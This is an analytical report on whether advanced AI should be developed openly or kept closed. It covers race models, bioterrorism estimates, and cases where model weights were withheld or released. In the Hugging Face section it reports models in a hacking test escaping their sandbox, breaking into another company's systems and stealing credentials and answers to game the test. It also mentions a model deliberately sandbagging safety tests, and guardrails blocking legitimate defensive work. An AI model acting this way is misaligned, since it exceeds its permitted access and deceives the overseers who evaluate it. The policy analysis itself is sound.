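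When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that slightly reduces its safety, s, raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But lower safety also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the team chooses complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

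With enmity at its maximum of 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know about capability | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capability, a result Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take safety risks, and so does a leader that sees a strong rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than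 one.

Publishing a system would probably affect several parts of this model. It lets more teams compete, and it reduces the differences between them because they can all start from the same code, which is like lowering μ. Near μ = 0, when capability hardly matters, teams in the model take no precautions. Publication also shows rivals how far the developer has got. But sharing might make the teams less hostile, and Armstrong and colleagues list shared technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. If enmity falls to 0.5 while μ is 1 and nobody knows any capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. Two rivals might therefore reduce the danger by sharing their work with each other, but publishing it to the world would also let new teams compete.

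The model shows how incentives might work, but it cannot predict the chance of a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful and that only the winner's precautions matter. They also assume that cutting safety always speeds a team up, but teams might gain little by skipping tests that also help them find faults in their own product.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom imagines a team that has a fully working AI but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. With a long lead, the team can stop and do that work. If many competitors have nearly the same system, stopping may just give the lead to someone less careful. A safety method that makes the AI a hundred times slower creates a similar problem. Bostrom expects a large enough group of competitors to include at least one willing to go ahead without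 adequate safeguards.

Some kinds of openness seem desirable to Bostrom, such as sharing safety techniques and letting outsiders supervise a project's plans, because a developer can do both without handing over the means to launch. Bostrom also thinks open code makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Supporters of open development usually consider this advantage more important than the danger of a race.

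### Where the simple calculations overstate the risk

Fifty holders of a system may not judge its safety independently, because they may read the same safety evaluation or trust the same expert. In a comment on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, one reader imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion on some subject from a single guru. Agreement among those people would be little more evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

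Correlated errors reduce the danger in the earlier example. Suppose half the variance in each holder's error comes from a source they all share and half is the holder's own. With a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of five holders launches falls from 58% to about 41%, and for twenty holders it falls from 97% to about 65%. If every holder made the same error, the chance would be 16% however many there were. Assuming independence can therefore greatly overstate the risk, but additional holders still add considerable risk unless their judgements are almost identical. An open licence also lets in people who distrust the developer's experts, and their judgements are likely to be the most independent.

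Holders also differ in ability. If fifty parties download a proto-AGI but only three have the skill and hardware to finish and launch it, and each of the three has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one launches it is 14%. It would be 92% if all fifty were capable. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) considered a very large number of capable parties particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, progress depends more on software than on computing power, individuals' access to computing power grows quickly, and organisations are bad at keeping software secret. The enormous cost of training today's leading models makes this scenario less likely, but that cost matters less once a developer has published the weights.

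Bergal also describes a scenario in which someone builds a safe AGI first, but it cannot protect people from an unsafe one that follows soon afterwards. Finishing first would then not be enough, and an early version that Dr. Good had published could still cause a disaster.

Some features of the unilateralist's curse model make it understate the risk of publishing AI. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good and that an action has the same value whoever takes it. But some people who hold a published system might launch it for profit, and a launch by someone who has removed the safeguards could be much more dangerous than the developer's would have been.

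Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but points out that institutions often keep the curse under control. If a researcher's computer program finds a promising malaria drug but warns of possible side effects, the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because later testing exists to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protections, especially for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. A holder who launches a downloaded system on private hardware skips the kind of later testing that makes the malaria example safe.

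*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without general consent have often done great good, citing Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov among others. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice to defer to the group might not have improved history overall. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse usefully offset this.

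Petrov is an odd example to use in defence of open release. In 1983 the Soviet officer judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. His restraint mattered because the warning had to pass through him. A developer who refuses to launch a published system has no such control, since others with copies can launch it themselves. The essay accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution, but argues that people there should rely on evidence of specific harms instead of a general rule against acting alone. This is reasonable advice for ordinary software, but for a new kind of AI that evidence might arrive only after the launch.

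### Whether early accidents would give a warning

The first careless launch may involve a weak system, which might do limited damage and teach people to be more careful. Wide access would then reveal the danger while there was still time to act. Alexander makes a similar argument about misuse by criminals in a 2026 essay, reasoning that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. Alexander expects governments to respond with a ban as soon as someone kills even two people in an AI-assisted anthrax attack. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero.

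Astral Codex Ten also names the main weakness of this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that AI could go from helping attackers a little to helping them enormously before anyone attempts an attack. Alexander thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as AI made them easier, and that damage from hacking would alarm people first anyway.

Alexander doesn't extend the argument to a superintelligent AI trying to take over. Such a system would avoid alarming anyone until it was ready, so Alexander thinks waiting for a warning would be foolish. Proto-AGI is an intermediate case, because an early version might fail clumsily and in public, but a holder might also improve it past that stage in private. If people got a warning, they could stop further releases, but a ban would also have to apply to every holder still able to launch.

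### If the only holder is reckless

Restricting a system to one developer helps only if that developer is reasonably careful. Suppose a reckless company has a 50% chance of launching its system unsafely. If thirteen careful holders had the system instead, each with an independent 5% chance of launching it unsafely, the chance of at least one unsafe launch would be slightly lower, at 49%.

The reckless company still has its system after publishing it. If ten careful parties also gain the ability to launch, each with a 5% chance of an unsafe launch, the total chance of an unsafe launch rises from 50% to 70%. For publication to reduce the total, outside scrutiny would have to make the company much more careful, or improve the system enough to make everyone's launch safer. If the ten other holders stayed at 5% each, the company's own chance would have to fall from 50% to about 16% just to bring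 the total back to 50%.

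## The case that open development makes the system safer

Supporters of open development argue that openness changes what developers build, because outsiders find faults and contribute improvements. They add that it gives more people the means to respond when somebody else launches something harmful. Counting only the people who could launch a system leaves out both effects. If both are large enough, an openly developed system with many holders could be safer than a secret one with a single holder.

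### Outsiders looking for faults

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Bill Hibbard argued for openness partly as a protection against corruption. Officials and company directors act on behalf of other people but may serve themselves instead, so the people they represent need to see what they are doing. Hibbard thought that whoever designed or paid for a superhuman AI would in effect be acting for all of humanity and would face intense temptation, so the public needed to see the design.

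His other main argument was that publishing a design helps people find errors in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute hoped to prove that an AI would stay friendly to humans however much it changed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only needed to prove something about its intentions. Hibbard sided with Legg. He argued that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a proof about them would also have to cover what it could achieve there. If no proof is possible, he thought the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in the design. Even if a proof is possible, publication helps people find mistakes in it and check that the design meets its conditions.

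Goertzel and Pitt made a similar argument, citing Linus's law, a programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They added that outside theorists can find specific flaws only if they can see a specific design.

Linus's law fits a system like OpenCog better than it fits today's models. A programmer can read an algorithm and notice a mistake, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Anyone who has the weights can still run experiments on the model. Timing also matters. Users find many bugs in ordinary software after its release, and the developers then fix them. With a proto-AGI, somebody might launch the faulty version before anyone noticed the fault.

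More scrutiny might also speed up everything equally, leaving no more time for safety work than before. Bostrom gives two reasons why safety might gain more. Developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get quicker and clearer feedback when it fails at a task. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving somebody else's product. But safety researchers tend to publish their work anyway, so more openness might mainly speed up other AI research. It could also bring less careful people into an exceptionally careful project.

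### How closed groups fail

Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for open development intuitive and gave qualitative reasons for it, without claiming to have proved that it was safer. The first reason was their distrust of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone. Such a group may keep an AGI secret and still lose control of it. Someone could subvert the group's leaders, outsiders could take the system by force, or a member could defect for money, for power or after an internal quarrel.

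Goertzel and Pitt weighed this against the danger that terrorists would fork an open project. They observed that much knowledge about dangerous technologies was already public, yet terrorist groups made little use of it. People who join such groups tend to lack the skill to turn published research into working systems. They admitted that nobody could estimate how much protection this gives, and concluded that neither approach was a complete solution. The protection would also shrink if the published system could supply the missing skill, which is the main worry about AI and biological weapons.

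Hibbard thought it misleading to compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose details governments have kept secret, arguably to humanity's benefit. A small group that controls nuclear weapons has good reason not to use them, because it would destroy wealth and lose its legitimacy, but a group that controls a superhuman AI could use it selfishly without destroying anything and would gain power by doing so.

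Hibbard accepted that malicious or incompetent people might build harmful AIs from an open design. He answered that good and competent people would have to build better ones first and use them to stop the harmful ones. He expected them to have time, because progress would be gradual, and to have the resources, because democratic governments have more than any other institution. Progress has so far been fairly gradual, but the leading models have been built by private companies, most of which have not used an open design.

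Hibbard also cited his own experience. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he describes as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation, and none of his fears about releasing it came true. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it also concerns software that nobody could do much harm with.

### Whether openness produces a better AGI

In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel argued that a small group working in secret would build a different AGI from a large community working in public, and expected the open one to be more robust and more beneficial. People usually ask whether a particular AGI would be safer with a few good people or with everyone, but Goertzel objected that this overlooks how it was built.

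Goertzel thought open development would make an AGI safer partly because a variety of people would work on it. He also thought that business goals, even harmless ones, lead developers to overlook promising approaches and some risks. He conceded that commercial projects had made better user interfaces, but thought that building an AGI was more like building the core of an operating system, which open-source programmers do well. A small group of experts could still fork the shared code and perfect its own version, so it would lose little from openness.

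Goertzel then compared three ways in which things could go wrong:

- A malevolent group gets hold of an AGI.
- A group with broadly beneficial goals gets hold of one, but it goes wrong anyway.
- A group with narrow goals, such as profit or national security, gets hold of one and it goes wrong.

Openness seems to make the first more likely. But if openness produces a better AGI, secrecy makes the second more likely, and especially the third. Other people's reactions to secrecy matter too. The public might see a company's secret AGI as a means of manipulating them, and hackers might attack it. A secret military AGI could set off an arms race.

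This argument succeeds only if the improvement in quality is large. Suppose a closed AGI has one holder, with a 5% chance of launching it unsafely. If an open version had three capable holders acting independently, each one's chance would have to fall to 1.7% to keep the chance of at least one unsafe launch at 5%. With fifty holders, it would have to fall to 0.1%. Goertzel did not estimate the improvement, and claimed only that neither side had a decisive argument. A better system also offers little protection against a malevolent group, which can change the system's goals and keep its abilities.

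Today's models are a poor test of Goertzel's prediction. The most capable ones are closed, which counts against it. But most leading open-weight models come from single companies, which publish the weights after training. These models have had much less help from a wide community than Goertzel had in mind.

### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

Openness might also make the world safer by stopping any one organisation from getting too far ahead. In the forum dispute of 2010, a defender of open-source AGI called it an equalising force. If an open project's leaders behaved badly, others could fork it, as the developers of LibreOffice had just done for fear of what Oracle would do with their software.

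The commenter who had called open-source AGI disastrously bad replied that this reversed cause and effect, because organisations inclined to abuse their users do not publish their code. A fork also gives people good software, but it does not stop somebody else from running a harmful AI. The defender answered that good software is itself a kind of defence. People with their own capable AI can anticipate and prepare for attacks, while people without one would be helpless against a secret AI on someone else's server.

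The critic thought that openness would protect people from a bad organisation only if four conditions held, and gave each a probability.

| Condition | Critic's probability | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI reaches a point where it suddenly improves itself enormously | 0.4 | One AI gets so far ahead that the others cannot respond |
| Everyone has to share their code, including improvements | 0.2 | A bad organisation adds secret improvements to the shared code and takes the lead |
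| Competing AIs stay in a stable balance at every stage of their development | 0.05 | One AI, or an alliance of them, overpowers the rest |
| Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable | 0.5 | Reckless developers overtake careful ones, with AIs whose goals may change |

If the conditions were independent, the chance that all four held would be 0.2%. They probably aren't independent, since a stable balance is more likely if no AI can suddenly leap ahead. But the combined chance cannot be higher than that of the least likely condition, which is 5%.

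The defender thought a probability of 0.2 was far too high for the second condition and fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret. But he or she did not think the argument needed all four conditions to hold. Openness only had to make an even balance of power more likely and a corrupt winner less likely. This is a reasonable reply if the danger is that one organisation gradually becomes too powerful. It is weaker if a single launch could be irreversible, because a rough balance might not prevent that launch.

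The first condition seems more likely to hold than it did in 2010, because no developer has yet pulled far ahead of all the others. The second has clearly failed, because permissive licences such as the MIT licence let a company build on an open model and keep its improvements secret, and the leading developers publish neither the code nor the weights of their best models.

The fourth is harder to judge, but developers sometimes give up capability for safety. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without this and related measures. The example concerns a model's skills, not the stability of its goals, but it shows why a less careful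 competitor might skip such a step.

The third condition, a stable balance between AIs, is still the most doubtful. Bostrom points out that having many AIs would not guarantee that any of them acted in humans' interests. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. AIs built from the same open code might also share the same flaw, so openness could produce more AIs that all fail together. They could also interact in unexpected and harmful ways, as much simpler trading programs did in the stock market's Flash Crash.

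If several AIs could restrain one another, a single developer might be better placed to build them, since it could make them equally strong. Bostrom's strongest argument for separate developers is that they would give their AIs different goals, and the AIs might then compete to offer humans good terms, as companies compete for customers. But that competition might require a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law.

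### Hugging Face and the argument from defence

In July 2026 a large group of technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, applied the argument to open-weight models in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers. They acknowledged that open weights carry real risks, but argued that defenders need models with comparable capabilities because attackers already use advanced AI. They added that closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in the argument because they sell chips, computing services or software to people who use open-weight models.

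An attack earlier that month had given them a good example. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with their safety guardrails turned off. The models' only route to the internet was a server for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, got out, and reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Over about four days they broke into the company's systems, stole credentials and took three partial sets of answers, which turned out to be for a different test.

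Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their guardrails could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. It finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the records outside its systems. OpenAI confirmed that this work was already under way when its staff contacted Hugging Face.

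The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Help Net Security goes further, concluding that effective defence would have been impossible without switching away from the commercial models. That seems too strong, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack and could have analysed the records more slowly. But the attack lasted only about four days, so saving days was valuable.

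A closed model could have done the same work if its developer had trusted Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI admitted the company to its trusted access programme after the attack, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. Such a programme can prevent refusals, at least for organisations that join before they need it, but those organisations would still have to send sensitive records to another company. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

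The attack also supports the companies' claim that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, since the attack came from OpenAI's own closed models. But if OpenAI had published their weights, anyone could have run them with the guardrails removed.

Open-weight models do not yet give defenders capabilities comparable to those of the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found that Moonshot's new open-weight model performed significantly below the most recent closed models with strong cyber capabilities. Defenders may not need an equally capable model for every task, since GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack. Moonshot says that open weights help more organisations inspect and secure their software, but it aims not to release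 weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability.

### Why biology may be different

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the letter. He agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and denied that Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, had ever advocated banning open ones. But he rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei wanted developers to settle such questions by testing models before release.

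His example shows why the Hugging Face case may not generalise. A software company can fix a flaw and install the fix on its own computers within days. After a new virus escapes, scientists have to develop a vaccine, factories have to make it and health workers have to give it to people. AI can speed up only some of these steps.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought that releasing open-weight models might do more good than harm even if they can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing the weights of such models, rather than keeping them closed behind good safeguards, would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. In most years nobody would die, but the average reflects a small additional chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people.

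Greenblatt put the additional chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". If an attack killed 30 million people, a 0.1% chance would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, and an average of 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33%. He called the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are or whether one well-publicised attack would inspire others. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion in annual damage, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

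Greenblatt thought the benefits of open-weight models might still outweigh the deaths from releasing them, because the models could reduce the risk that AI takes over. Researchers outside the leading companies can fine-tune such models, study their internal workings and use versions that don't refuse requests. Wide access also shows the public what AI can do. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average.

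With 8.2 billion people alive, 20% is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open-weight models would need to reduce that number by only about one part in 16,000 to offset a year of the deaths Greenblatt expects from biological weapons, but an equally small increase would double the harm. His conclusion depends on this small effect, which nobody has measured. He listed one way the models might increase deaths, by helping outsiders make AI more capable, and did not try to justify in full his view that the overall effect was good.

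He did not advocate such releases, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thought a company that went ahead would be acting unilaterally and aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against releases at this level. He expected the benefits of release to shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

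Greenblatt would probably oppose releasing the weights of a model that could do any of the following:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast;
- copy itself, survive and adapt without human help;
- significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, though he was less certain about this one.

He would also object if a release revealed important new methods that other leading developers did not already know. If researchers largely solved the problem of misaligned AI, he might support releasing even very capable models, depending on the danger from biological weapons.

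### Objections and other estimates

One reader objected that Greenblatt had overestimated how much safety research uses large open models. The reader wrote that researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and mostly worked with much smaller models. If so, developers could keep most of the benefit by releasing only small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones. People who replied agreed that the benefit was uncertain, but pointed out that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move on to larger ones.

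Another reader doubted that terrorists try to kill as many people as possible, since they ignore many easier ways to do it. Greenblatt agreed that this made the risk much smaller, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify his low probabilities. Others raised dangers that his estimate leaves out. North Korea probably could not train a leading model but might be able to fine-tune one for several harmful purposes. A dangerous model might also deliberately perform badly in its developer's tests, leading the developer to publish it by mistake.

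According to a copy of Greenblatt's essay that names its commenters, Vasco Grilo used the record since 1900 to calculate that epidemics and pandemics already cause about 2.36 million expected deaths a year. The deaths in Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that. Grilo did not know whether this was too high or too low.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a lower estimate, based on a more explicit model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the likely number of deaths. Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. In this scenario, without further safeguards, the yearly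 chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose by 12,000 a year.

This is about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure, but the two estimates are compatible. Righetti's 90% range for total yearly deaths in this scenario is 1,200 to 305,000, and his model leaves out larger groups and states. If AI also helped people discover dangerous new viruses, his central estimate of total deaths rises to 50,000 a year.

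In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

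The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if governments required leading models to stay closed, companies protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and suppliers of synthetic DNA screened customers and orders. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from keeping the weights closed.

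Screening matters to this dispute because it would also hinder people who use open-weight models. Greenblatt thought that much better screening could eliminate most of the risk at the capability level he considered. If he is right, governments could make open-weight releases far less dangerous without restricting the models. They have been slow to require screening. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) dates the first serious bipartisan legislation to make it mandatory to spring 2026.

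### Effects in the short run and the long run

Greenblatt expects open-weight models to cause harm soon and perhaps reduce a larger danger later. In 2017, Bostrom expected nearly the reverse. He thought sharing code and research would be mostly good in the short run, because more people could use existing methods at little cost. But he thought that in the long run it could make the race to build advanced AI closer and take away the leader's chance to pause for safety work.

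Bostrom and Greenblatt disagree partly because they considered different kinds of openness. Bostrom was writing mainly about sharing code and scientific ideas, which helps rivals build their own systems. Greenblatt was writing about releasing a finished model's weights, which are more useful for studying or misusing that model than for building a better one. Bostrom also counted outside researchers' work on leading systems as an important advantage of openness, and this is the benefit Greenblatt emphasises.

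How much weight the long run deserves also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive today have a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI sooner, and openness may speed up its development. People who give future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing. For them, avoiding a closer and more dangerous race to develop AI matters much more than getting its benefits somewhat sooner.

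Openness prevents a small group from taking control if the group's advantage would have come from secret algorithms. But if everyone already has the shared code and enough computing power, and only one last idea is missing, a few people working in a garage might find it first and take control. If development were closed, they would also have to discover all the earlier ideas, which large organisations are better placed to do.

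Bostrom considered whether a project could get the benefits of openness without the later costs by starting open and closing at the right time. Early openness might do little to make the race closer, because most of what the project published early would have spread by the critical stage anyway. But a project that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share advanced AI. That promise was one of the main reasons to favour openness, because it could make rivals less afraid of losing and so less inclined to cut corners. OpenAI made such a promise when it was founded, but within weeks Sutskever and Musk had privately agreed to retreat from it.

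## How long withholding has delayed others

OpenAI first publicly retreated from that promise in February 2019, when it withheld most of a language model called GPT-2. Other developers have since withheld a model or its weights, citing safety. The dates of these cases make it possible to compare when a developer withheld something with when others had it anyway.

Withholding a system delays a rival company only until it builds an equivalent for its own use. People who want to run such a system themselves, without anyone's permission, usually have to wait until some developer publishes the weights.

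### GPT-2 and LLaMA

GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs of English on almost any subject. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 with a paper describing the method, but released only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the other versions in May, August and November, and called this a staged release.

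Outsiders took about six months to catch up. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy of the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but OpenAI was trying to establish a habit of caution, and he thought no laboratory would hold back a dangerous system later if someone else always released a copy.

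On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of OpenAI's model. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and they argued that anyone malicious could have done the same. By withholding his copy, Leahy had therefore delayed a public one by about seven weeks, perhaps less in practice because his version turned out weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI released the original on 5 November, eleven weeks after the Brown copy.

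OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse with outside researchers and to build a detector, which recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 did so little harm that nobody can tell from it whether six months would be long enough to prepare for a dangerous system. A published method and a modest budget were enough to end the delay. Leading models now cost thousands of times more to train, and far fewer people could afford to repeat what Gokaslan and Cohen did.

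Meta's first LLaMA models stayed restricted for about a week. Meta announced them on 24 February 2023 and limited the weights to researchers who applied, to prevent misuse. On 3 March someone posted a link to a full copy on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little success, and in July it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

### Claude Mythos Preview

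Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access to it, mainly for fear of misuse. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic was concerned that attackers would use the next generation of models against the software that runs banks, hospitals, power grids and transport. It wanted AI developers, software companies, security researchers and governments to find and patch the flaws first. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the announcement, deals with a separate danger, that the model itself might act against its developer's intentions.

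Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They used the time to look for flaws, and according to Cyber Security News, the project's first report covered more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. The research organisation Epoch AI later used an open-weight model to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A head start is therefore worth less if defenders spend it publishing fixes that take weeks to reach people's computers.

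The full restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released a version called Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* says it uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners that day with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, Anthropic found. The public got most of the model's abilities but not its hacking ability, and Anthropic kept the weights. Access was interrupted soon afterwards, and SecureWorld's *Alert* describes Fable 5 as offline, with no public timeline for its return.

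OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another closed model with a similar level of ability, on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos. It was the other model in which the UK's AISI saw an exceptional jump in cyber ability that month. OpenAI must have been training it well before the Mythos announcement, so nothing Anthropic withheld could have slowed it. But OpenAI also kept the weights and gave only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models, so a second company having such a model did not make it available to everyone else.

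In June, just after Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, some commentators concluded that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos had already failed. SecureWorld called the release a direct test of whether locking down Mythos would slow adversaries, and thought "the early answer looks like 'no'", because GLM-5.2 was finding bugs about as well as Mythos. It cited the security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who had helped design export controls. Both had argued that restricting American models does not slow the spread of these abilities without a plan for when adversaries build comparable open models.

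Later tests suggest that this conclusion came too early. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". AISI found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, before the jump in April. Finding a bug is also easier than building a working attack from it. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to take control of a program through flaws in 100 pieces of open-source software. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of cases and GLM-5.2 in none.

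GLM-5.3, which followed in August, came much closer. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* describes results Anthropic published on 29 September. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of cases on the same test. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack from a known flaw, it produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

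If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, anyone with the hardware could have run it at once. Instead, they waited about twenty weeks for an open-weight model nearly as good at building attacks. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has some interest in describing open ones as dangerous, but CAISI also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems.

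Twenty weeks is a meaningful delay, but many organisations need much longer to replace old software. The best closed models had also improved by then. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. By September, attackers could do what had worried Anthropic in April, though defenders with access to the best closed models still had an advantage.

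### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.AI briefly delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it gave selected security partners access and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. In a Reuters report that day, Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before. Wagner saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were managing such risks with more sophistication. He was not wholly disinterested, since Concordia had worked with Z.AI on a framework for those risks.

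The company had not set out to build a hacking tool as strong as this one. GLM-5.3 starts from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training on coding and similar tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding flaws. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". It gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
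|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within a six-hour budget, of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

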